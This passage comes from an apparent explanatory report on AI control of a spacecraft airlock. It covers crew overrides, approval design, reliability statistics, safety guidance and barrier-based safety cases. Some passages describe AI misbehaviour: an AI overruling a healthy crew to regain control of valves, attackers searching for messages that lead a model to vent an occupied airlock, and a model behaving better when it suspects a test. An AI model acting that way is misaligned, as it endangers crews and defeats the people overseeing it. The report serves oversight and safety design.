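The team then repeated the test in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at the Johnson Space Center where four people at a time live as if on a mission. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the design for the first crew. Each member worked alone on six failures, using the assistant for three of them. The crew then worked together on six harder failures, again using the assistant for three.

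After eight crews had each spent 45 days in the habitat, the assistant had made no significant difference to how fast they resolved failures, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Selva and colleagues had written in 2022 that all their results up to then favoured the assistant.

Selva discussed possible reasons on the podcast This Week in Space (2025). The HERA crews, which included engineers, pilots and nurses, had more experience than the laboratory participants and far more time to practise. They also had a better alternative to Daphne-AT, a one-page emergency chart that matched each pattern of readings to a cause and a procedure, while the laboratory participants had to use a manual of about ten pages. Selva suspects that a chart is enough for familiar failures, and perhaps faster than an assistant, but that an assistant would help more with unfamiliar ones.

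There is a good argument for posting a printed list of the dangerous valve and hatch combinations beside the airlock hatch. The list is short enough to fit on one card, and a failed AI can't alter it.

The trials are weaker evidence on whether a crew would catch a bad recommendation, because Daphne-AT was nearly always right. Participants quickly came to trust it. In later studies the team varied its accuracy, and trust rose and fell with it, but a crew can only adjust this way after seeing some mistakes. An airlock AI might make its first serious mistake after months without one. Also, nobody in the habitat was in danger, and Selva acknowledged that this changes how people behave.

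### What astronauts want

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed people who might have to live with such a system. She invited 73 members of NASA's astronaut office and 50 of its analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 27 who began the survey, 25 finished. About 63 per cent were analog astronauts and 30 per cent had flown in space.

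None of the people Anderson asked wanted a fully autonomous AI. The questions covered life support, routine checks, a broken carbon dioxide scrubber and a hull puncture that was leaking air. In all four cases, the most popular choice was an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. Nearly everyone wanted a human to be able to override the AI at all times, and in one scenario 92 per cent wanted it to be at least 99 per cent free of errors. They would accept only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, but more in scientific experiments.

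Anderson puts the margin of error at about 17.6 percentage points because so few people responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The unanimous rejection of full autonomy is still informative. But the survey measured preferences, and wanting an override for a punctured hull doesn't show that anyone could use it in time.

A 99 per cent standard would also be far too low for an airlock. If the AI gave 20 commands per spacewalk and got each right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one error would be about 18 per cent, assuming errors are independent. Respondents could choose "99%+", so many may have had a much stricter figure in mind.

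The "assistant" role is popular, but the FAA advises against calling automation an "assistant" or describing work with it as "teaming", because it worries that such words give people a wrong idea of what the system can do. A crew that thought of the AI as a colleague might assume it had looked through the window before asking to vent the airlock.

### An override for the crew, and a ship that can manage without them

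NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to carry out its crew's commands and to keep them alive when they can't give any. The table shows NASA's wording of the rule on crew override (HR-42) beside the rule on autonomous operation (HR-39).

| | Crew override (HR-42) | Autonomous operation (HR-39) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The crew can manually override higher-level software control and automation | The ship can run functions by itself if losing them would be catastrophic |
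| Danger it addresses | The automation does the wrong thing | Nobody is able to do the right thing |
| Limit | Applies only if switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe | Covers only functions whose loss would be catastrophic |
| Example for an airlock ship | A handle closes the vent whatever the computer commands | Pressure control and carbon dioxide removal continue while the crew are unconscious |

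"Autonomous" in HR-39 means independent of Earth, and NASA's guidance extends the rule to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated. The rule doesn't require an AI. The simple controllers that already regulate air on the space station fit it better than a language model does, because engineers can test them for every condition they are likely to meet.

A ship can meet both requirements if overriding the AI hands control to simpler systems. A crew member turns a switch that cuts the AI off from the valves. Springs close the vents, and separate controllers continue to maintain the pressure and clean the air. The crew can then operate the airlock by hand, but they don't have to do anything to stay alive. If the switch left every machine waiting for manual commands, a crew member who used it and then passed out would kill everyone aboard.

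The exception in HR-42 matters when the airlock is halfway through a cycle. If someone disconnects the AI while the lock is filling with air for an injured astronaut, stopping the flow could be fatal. A simple controller should keep filling the lock until a person takes hold of the manual valve.

The ship also needs a way to tell whether the crew are incapacitated, but the AI should not make that judgment, because it could declare a healthy crew unfit and take back control of the valves, much as HAL overruled Bowman. An independent timer could prompt the crew to press a button whenever oxygen is low or manual control has lasted a long time. If nobody pressed it, the simple controllers would take over and the AI would stay disconnected. People short of oxygen make bad decisions, as on Helios 522, so the crew's override should let them bypass the AI without releasing the mechanical interlocks.

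NASA also wants people on the ground to be able to control a crewed ship remotely where this would prevent a catastrophe, but its note on that rule does not require constant radio coverage. Remote control can therefore help with slow problems, but the ship must be able to survive fast ones without it.

NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company was meeting the requirement for manual control of its lunar lander, which is meant to let the crew override automated systems during descent. NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, reported the disagreement in March 2026 in an audit of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building for NASA's return to the Moon. Blue Origin's manual controls were still undecided. According to the audit, quoted by ArcaMax, manual control is a key part of certifying the landers to carry people and of an "essential crew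 survival strategy". NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* adds that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface.

That dispute is about flying, and NASA's human-rating rules separately require that the crew be able to control flight path and attitude. But builders and NASA could have the same disagreement about an airlock. For example, a "close vent" button that works through the AI might pass as an override in a design review.

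### What makes an approval real

An approval protects the crew only if the person giving it could recognize a wrong request. If the AI reports that the airlock is empty and asks to vent it, a crew member who approves after seeing only that report has not checked whether anyone is inside.

To check a command independently, the approver needs a window into the airlock and a pressure gauge connected directly to it. The control panel could require them to enter the gauge reading before it accepts an approval, which forces them to look. A simple circuit can block the command if the number they enter disagrees with a second sensor.

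As NASA recommends, the prompt should state plainly what the command will do, for example, "This will empty the airlock. One person is inside. Suit not sealed." Fixed software should write the prompt from sensor data, because an AI that is wrong about the airlock would repeat its mistake in the prompt. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps observations, inferences and actions separate, and needs the crew's authorisation before it responds to a fault. It can also ask a person or a robot to gather missing evidence. On an airlock display, "motion sensor: no movement" would be an observation and "lock empty" an inference. Showing them separately could save someone lying unconscious on the floor. The prototype's parts work together, but its developers have not yet measured whether it improves decisions.

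Requiring a second person's approval guards against one person's mistake, and against a commander who wants to kill a colleague. If each approver would miss one bad request in ten, independent checks would let through one in 100. If the second person copies the first half the time, about one in 18 gets through. The second approver should therefore answer before seeing the first one's decision, and preferably from the other side of the hatch. On a small crew, only letting air out should require two approvals, so that when two people are outside and a third is asleep, the airlock can refill without anyone having to wake up.

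An AI with access to the ship's computers might be able to press an on-screen button, and a tired astronaut can press it by reflex. A physical key or a handle on the vent line avoids both problems. If the handle is beside the window into the airlock, the person who turns it can also see who is inside.

A crew that approves 40 commands a day will give 36,000 approvals on a 900-day mission, nearly all of them for harmless commands, and will soon approve without reading. If only venting needs approval, the crew might give 50 approvals in the whole mission, and each request will stand out. Designers can keep requests rare by letting the AI carry out harmless commands without asking and by removing its access to dangerous ones it doesn't need.

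Drills that include unsafe requests, run with the vent handle locked shut, would also help the crew catch bad commands. Airport X-ray machines similarly show screeners occasional pictures of fake weapons to keep them looking for real ones. Parasuraman's volunteers were much better at catching missed faults when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests that a crew who sometimes see the system fail will watch it more closely. The drills would also show how often the crew approve a request that would be fatal outside a drill.

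The crew can also approve some commands before they are urgent. Before a spacewalk, they could check and approve the whole entry sequence. An astronaut with a torn suit could then start it with the request button outside, without waiting for a colleague or a reply from Earth.

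## How much evidence would justify handing over control?

If the crew approve a command hours ahead, or let the AI act without asking, their safety depends on how often the AI is wrong. The claim that the AI can be trusted therefore needs to specify a failure rate under stated conditions. For example, it might say that this version of the AI, on this ship, will order a fatal venting in fewer than one in a million airlock cycles.

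The right measure of reliability depends on the job, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They suggest a failure rate over time for software that actively controls something dangerous, and the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that acts only when called on. An airlock AI does both jobs, since it could open a vent at any time and has to let astronauts in when they ask. Counting failures per airlock cycle is simpler, and it is fair for venting if the crew cut power to the vent valves between spacewalks.

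The crew's trust in the AI is a separate matter. In a 2004 review, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See called trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. A crew who have watched an AI cycle the airlock 200 times without a mistake may feel sure of it, but that record cannot rule out a fatal error rate of one in 67 cycles.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI has a chance p of making a fatal error in each cycle, and that the cycles are independent. The chance of n cycles in a row without a fatal error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

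(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), so np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The highest plausible rate is therefore about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, for use with more than 30 cases. For fewer cases, the exact equation is better. For the six clean runs in Habdank's lunar habitat, the exact equation gives the 39 per cent limit, while the rule of three would give 50 per cent.

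| Cycles without a fatal error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 481 (every spacewalk in NASA's count to August 2024) | 1 in 160 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

Supporting a claim of one fatal error per million airlock cycles takes about three million cycles without a fatal error. Astronauts had made 281 spacewalks for the International Space Station by 6 August 2026, according to Space.com's *'One more step'* (2026). At that rate, about ten a year, three million would take roughly 300,000 years. If one fatal error occurred, about 4.7 million cycles would be needed in total.

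Littlewood and Strigini mention that a lower standard makes sense in surgery, because surgeons are known to make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. Human crews have not shown a fatality rate as low as one in a million either, since their 481 spacewalks without a death rule out only a rate above about one in 160. Hardware also protects spacewalkers from their own slips, so an AI should be held to the same standard as the crews only if the same hardware guards against its mistakes.

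Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely the next stretch of work is to go well, which matters more to a crew about to leave. For somebody with no other information about the system, the chance of t more failure-free hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). If we count cycles instead of hours, an AI that has completed 200 without a fatal error has an 80 per cent chance of completing the 50 ventings of a long mission without one. To raise that to 99.9 per cent, it would need a record of about 50,000 failure-free cycles. Someone with good reasons to expect a safe system could start from a more favourable estimate, but their confidence would then rest almost entirely on those reasons rather than on the tests.

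### Why testers can't simply keep going

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for aircraft software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Seeing it fail once would take an average of 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at the same time.

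Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the standard, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same slowdown in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total time testers had run it grew almost 12-fold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

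A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can assume software is even as reliable after a fix as it was before, and that running it for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to find out. Updating a language model raises the same problem. A developer who retrains a model to stop it deferring to suspicious messages may also change how it responds to an astronaut's request to come in. The count of cycles without a failure then starts again, or nearly so. A ship should keep the same model for a whole mission unless the model's known faults are worse than the uncertainty of a new version.

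A developer could point instead to its record with earlier models. If all n of them met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten models. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance.

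Designers cannot multiply the error rates of two different AIs that check each other to find how often both will fail. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Two versions can also appear independent through years of testing. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and both fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

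IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

### Three million cycles in a simulator

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which may apply to an airlock. A system that rarely receives new inputs needs far less testing time if each test runs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their one-in-a-billion standard takes 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but 16 days for a system with one input a month. They add that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking each answer also takes time.

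An airlock on a long mission might cycle once a month. A language model might need five minutes to work through a simulated cycle with the waiting cut out. One copy would take 28 years to complete three million cycles, but a large developer could run a thousand copies side by side and finish in less than 11 days.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But confidence in the results is still limited by doubts about whether the simulator behaves like the real equipment and whether the "oracle", the program that decides if each run was safe, is reliable. If there is a one-in-100 chance that the simulator fails to reveal a fatal error, another million runs will not reduce the doubt below one in 100.

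The rule of three also assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Suppose the three million runs consist of 1,000 scenarios repeated 3,000 times each, and the AI nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario. The runs then amount to about 1,000 trials, which can't support a claimed failure rate lower than about one in 333. The scenarios may also leave out conditions that matter, such as an iced-over hatch sensor or an incomplete order shouted through an oxygen mask. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that there was no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, and a language model's inputs are far more varied than those of the programs they had in mind.

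The average error rate is almost irrelevant against attackers, because they choose the input. Suppose one plausible message in a million would lead the AI to vent an occupied airlock. An attacker with a copy of the model can try three million messages in private and, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The attack would then succeed even if the developer's clean record were genuine.

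A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" in three-quarters of Habdank's runs before any attack began. If a developer counted only runs without such words, three million clean cycles would shrink to 750,000 and support a claimed failure rate of one in 250,000. Habdank found no link between those words and safer behaviour, so this adjustment might be too strict. It might also be too lenient, since a model can suspect a test without writing so.

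Simulation remains the best place to find out that an AI is unsafe, since nobody dies when it fails there. Designers learn more from a single run in which it vents an occupied airlock for no good reason than from thousands of runs without errors.

### Code checks that a neural network passes too easily

Engineers know that testing has limits, so they also inspect the program itself. For safety-critical software, NASA asks for tests that cover 100 per cent of the code and for a "cyclomatic complexity" of 15 or lower in each component. This measure counts the independent paths through a program. A component with no branches scores 1, and each yes-or-no decision adds 1.

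The coverage standard, modified condition/decision coverage, is stricter than running every line once. Tashakkor explains in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* that testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a command checker might allow venting only if the inner hatch is latched and every suit is sealed. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the hatch unlatched, and one with only a suit unsealed. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second test would expose the error because the checker would allow venting with the hatch unlatched.

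Both measures can give a neural network good scores that mean very little. The code that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers, and nearly all of it runs for every input. A handful of questions about the weather could therefore cover most of the code later used to decide whether to open a vent. The complexity score can also be low, since a basic routine for multiplying two grids of numbers has three loops and scores 4.

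The score also depends on how a programmer codes the network. In one common design, each unit passes on a number if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Writing out 1,000 such units as separate decisions would give a complexity score of 1,001, far over NASA's limit, even though the network would compute the same thing as the version written with loops.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. NASA's rules cover the weights indirectly, as loaded data, because they require tests of any loaded data, rules and scripts that affect hazardous behaviour. The written instructions that an AI agent reads when it starts are also loaded data. Nobody can find a rule about hatches by reading the weights, so testers have to try inputs and watch what happens, and the rule of three applies again.

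A builder can't avoid this testing by buying a model from a well-known company. NASA requires the same testing for off-the-shelf software as for custom software. Tashakkor cites the European rocket Ariane 5 as an example of what can happen without it. The rocket's first flight, in 1996, ended in an explosion after guidance software reused from Ariane 4 failed on the new rocket's faster trajectory.

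NASA's managers and technical authorities can waive the coverage and complexity requirements if a builder gives good reasons. A builder should not need a waiver for the part of the airlock that has to keep the air in. A checker for two hatches and a few valves can meet both requirements, and meeting them is real evidence for this kind of software because the rules it follows are written in its code.

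### What current guidance says about AI in safety functions

Several public bodies have published guidance on how to judge software whose behaviour is hard to predict from its code. None of it was written for an AI agent in charge of a crew's air, but it is consistent on the main question of how much evidence to require.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations and waterworks. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They hold people responsible for safety and want operators to be able to return the system to a safe state when the AI fails. An airlock's controls are also operational technology, and their operators have fewer ways to recover from a failure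 than those of a waterworks.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes what could replace line-by-line checking. It asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance across a defined range of operating conditions. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA leaves more independent systems to later guidance. EASA also assumes that the model stays frozen after approval, so the paper would not cover an AI that kept learning during a voyage.

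The defined range of conditions is the hardest part to apply to an AI agent that reads messages in ordinary language. Engineers can state the altitudes, light levels and runway types for a system that recognises runways from camera images, but nobody has a comparable way to list the messages an agent might receive.

Europe's space standards body, ECSS, published a handbook in November 2024 on developing, verifying and validating machine learning software. ECSS handbooks offer advice and set no requirements, so a builder could follow this one and still have to persuade a space agency that the result was safe enough.

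ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to the first class and use additional methods to fill the gaps for the second. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A large language model that decides when to open a valve would be hard to place in any class but the third. The report also discusses using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that an AI controls, which is the role of the vent valves and command checker.

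### Handing over in stages

A ship's designers could give an AI more authority as evidence accumulates, as the manager of NASA's water recycler did when she withdrew her night staff over about a month. She could see within hours if the recycler was going wrong, but an airlock failure gives less warning, so the AI must have no control over the valves in the early stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
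|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operates simulated valves and hatches | Frequent errors and weakness to known attacks | Behaviour on the real ship |
| Shadow mode | Reads live data and chooses commands that nothing carries out | How it copes with real sensors and real people | How it handles the results of its own commands |
| Advice | Suggests commands that the crew carry out | Whether the crew notice its mistakes | How safe it is without the crew |
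| Reversible commands | Changes things the crew can easily put right, such as a fan speed | How it reacts when equipment doesn't respond | Whether it makes rare lethal errors |
| Guarded commands | Operates one vent valve behind barriers it can't remove | How often the barriers have to stop it | How safe it would be without them |

In shadow mode, an AI makes decisions during a real mission, but the spacecraft doesn't execute them. This exposes the AI to faulty sensors and odd messages that a simulator's designers forgot to include. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to run its Solo system this way. Shadow mode tests single decisions much better than sequences. If the AI orders the inner hatch to latch and nothing latches it, later events won't match what the AI expected. The AI may then spend the rest of the airlock cycle dealing with a fault that doesn't exist, or work out that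 its commands have no effect.

A builder could add a ground test stage using a real airlock in a vacuum chamber, with instrumented dummies in place of people. At ten cycles a day, the test would reach 3,000 cycles in ten months, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 if no cycle went wrong. The hardware, sensors and timing would be real, but the messages would still come from the test team.

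Once the AI has guarded control, any command that a barrier blocks should count as a failure, even though nobody was hurt. Otherwise the AI could repeatedly try to vent an occupied airlock and still have a clean record, and the crew would learn of the danger only when a barrier failed. The designers should decide before the mission how many blocked commands will return the AI to the previous stage, because a crew might be tempted to excuse the first one after two years of smooth operation.

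Routine operation cannot supply all the evidence. An AI might go through 100 spacewalks without dealing with a torn suit or a forged order, so the designers have to stage those cases and repeat them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

### A safety case that rests on the barriers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the airlock, the main claim might be that the AI will cause a fatal venting in at most one cycle in a million. The argument for that claim can rely mostly on equipment that engineers can test and inspect.

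Let a be the chance that the AI orders a lethal venting in a given cycle, and b the chance that the barriers let such an order through. The chance of a death in that cycle is a × b, which must be at most one in a million. The rule of three then gives the number of cycles the AI still has to complete without ordering a lethal venting.

| Lethal orders that the barriers let through | Highest acceptable error rate for the AI | Clean cycles needed |
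|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1 million | No limit | None |

Suppose a command checker wrongly accepts one lethal order in 1,000, and the crew member at the hand-operated valve fails to stop one in ten of those. If these failures are independent, one lethal order in 10,000 gets through, and the AI needs 300 clean cycles. But if the same false reading misleads both the checker and the crew member for 1 per cent of lethal orders, about one in 99 gets through, and the AI needs around 30,000 clean cycles. A window into the lock would let the crew member check without relying on that reading, which would strengthen the safety case more than several years of extra testing.

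The second and third rows don't apply when there is an attacker, because *a* can no longer be treated as a fixed property of the AI. If a crew might receive messages like those that misled Grok 4.6, the designers should aim for the last row.

Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Engineers can test hardware for a 1-in-1,000 failure rate in a reasonable time. At one operation a minute, a valve completes 3,000 in 50 hours, though they would also need to test valves that have spent years in the cold, since a new one may be more reliable. They can't test independence the same way, because measuring how often both barriers fail together would take millions of trials. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical breakdowns in separate components with their own power supplies, but reject it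 for design mistakes, which is another reason to use barriers of different types.

Software barriers deserve limited credit. In 1993, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never allowed a safety case to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 2011 that their own 1993 work had not proposed a universal limit, and that what engineers can show depends on the system. They suggested that inspection and proof of a very simple program are better evidence that it has no faults than that it fails at a particular rate. The code of a checker for an airlock with 128 states might be simple enough for this kind of evidence, but the checker's sensors and the completeness of its rules would remain open to doubt.

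The value of b applies to each order, so the AI must not get unlimited attempts. If a barrier fails at random once in 1,000 orders, an AI that repeats a lethal order 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. This is another reason to lock the AI out after a rejected order until a person has looked inside the airlock.

With all this in place, the safety case needs no further evidence that the AI won't vent air, but barriers against venting don't help an astronaut who can't get back in. For that danger, the safety case relies on the backup entry program and the manual controls. If those fail together once in 1,000 times, the AI has to let people in at least 999 times in 1,000, and showing that takes about 3,000 entries without a failure. Most of these should be staged emergencies, because an AI that handles routine returns may still hesitate when a suit is leaking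 and two sensors disagree.

The argument holds only for the ship it describes. If an engineer later fitted the hand-operated valve with a motor connected to the ship's network, to save the crew a trip to the airlock, the AI could open both valves. The figure for b would rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 or worse, and the safety case would fail, even if the AI had never made a mistake.
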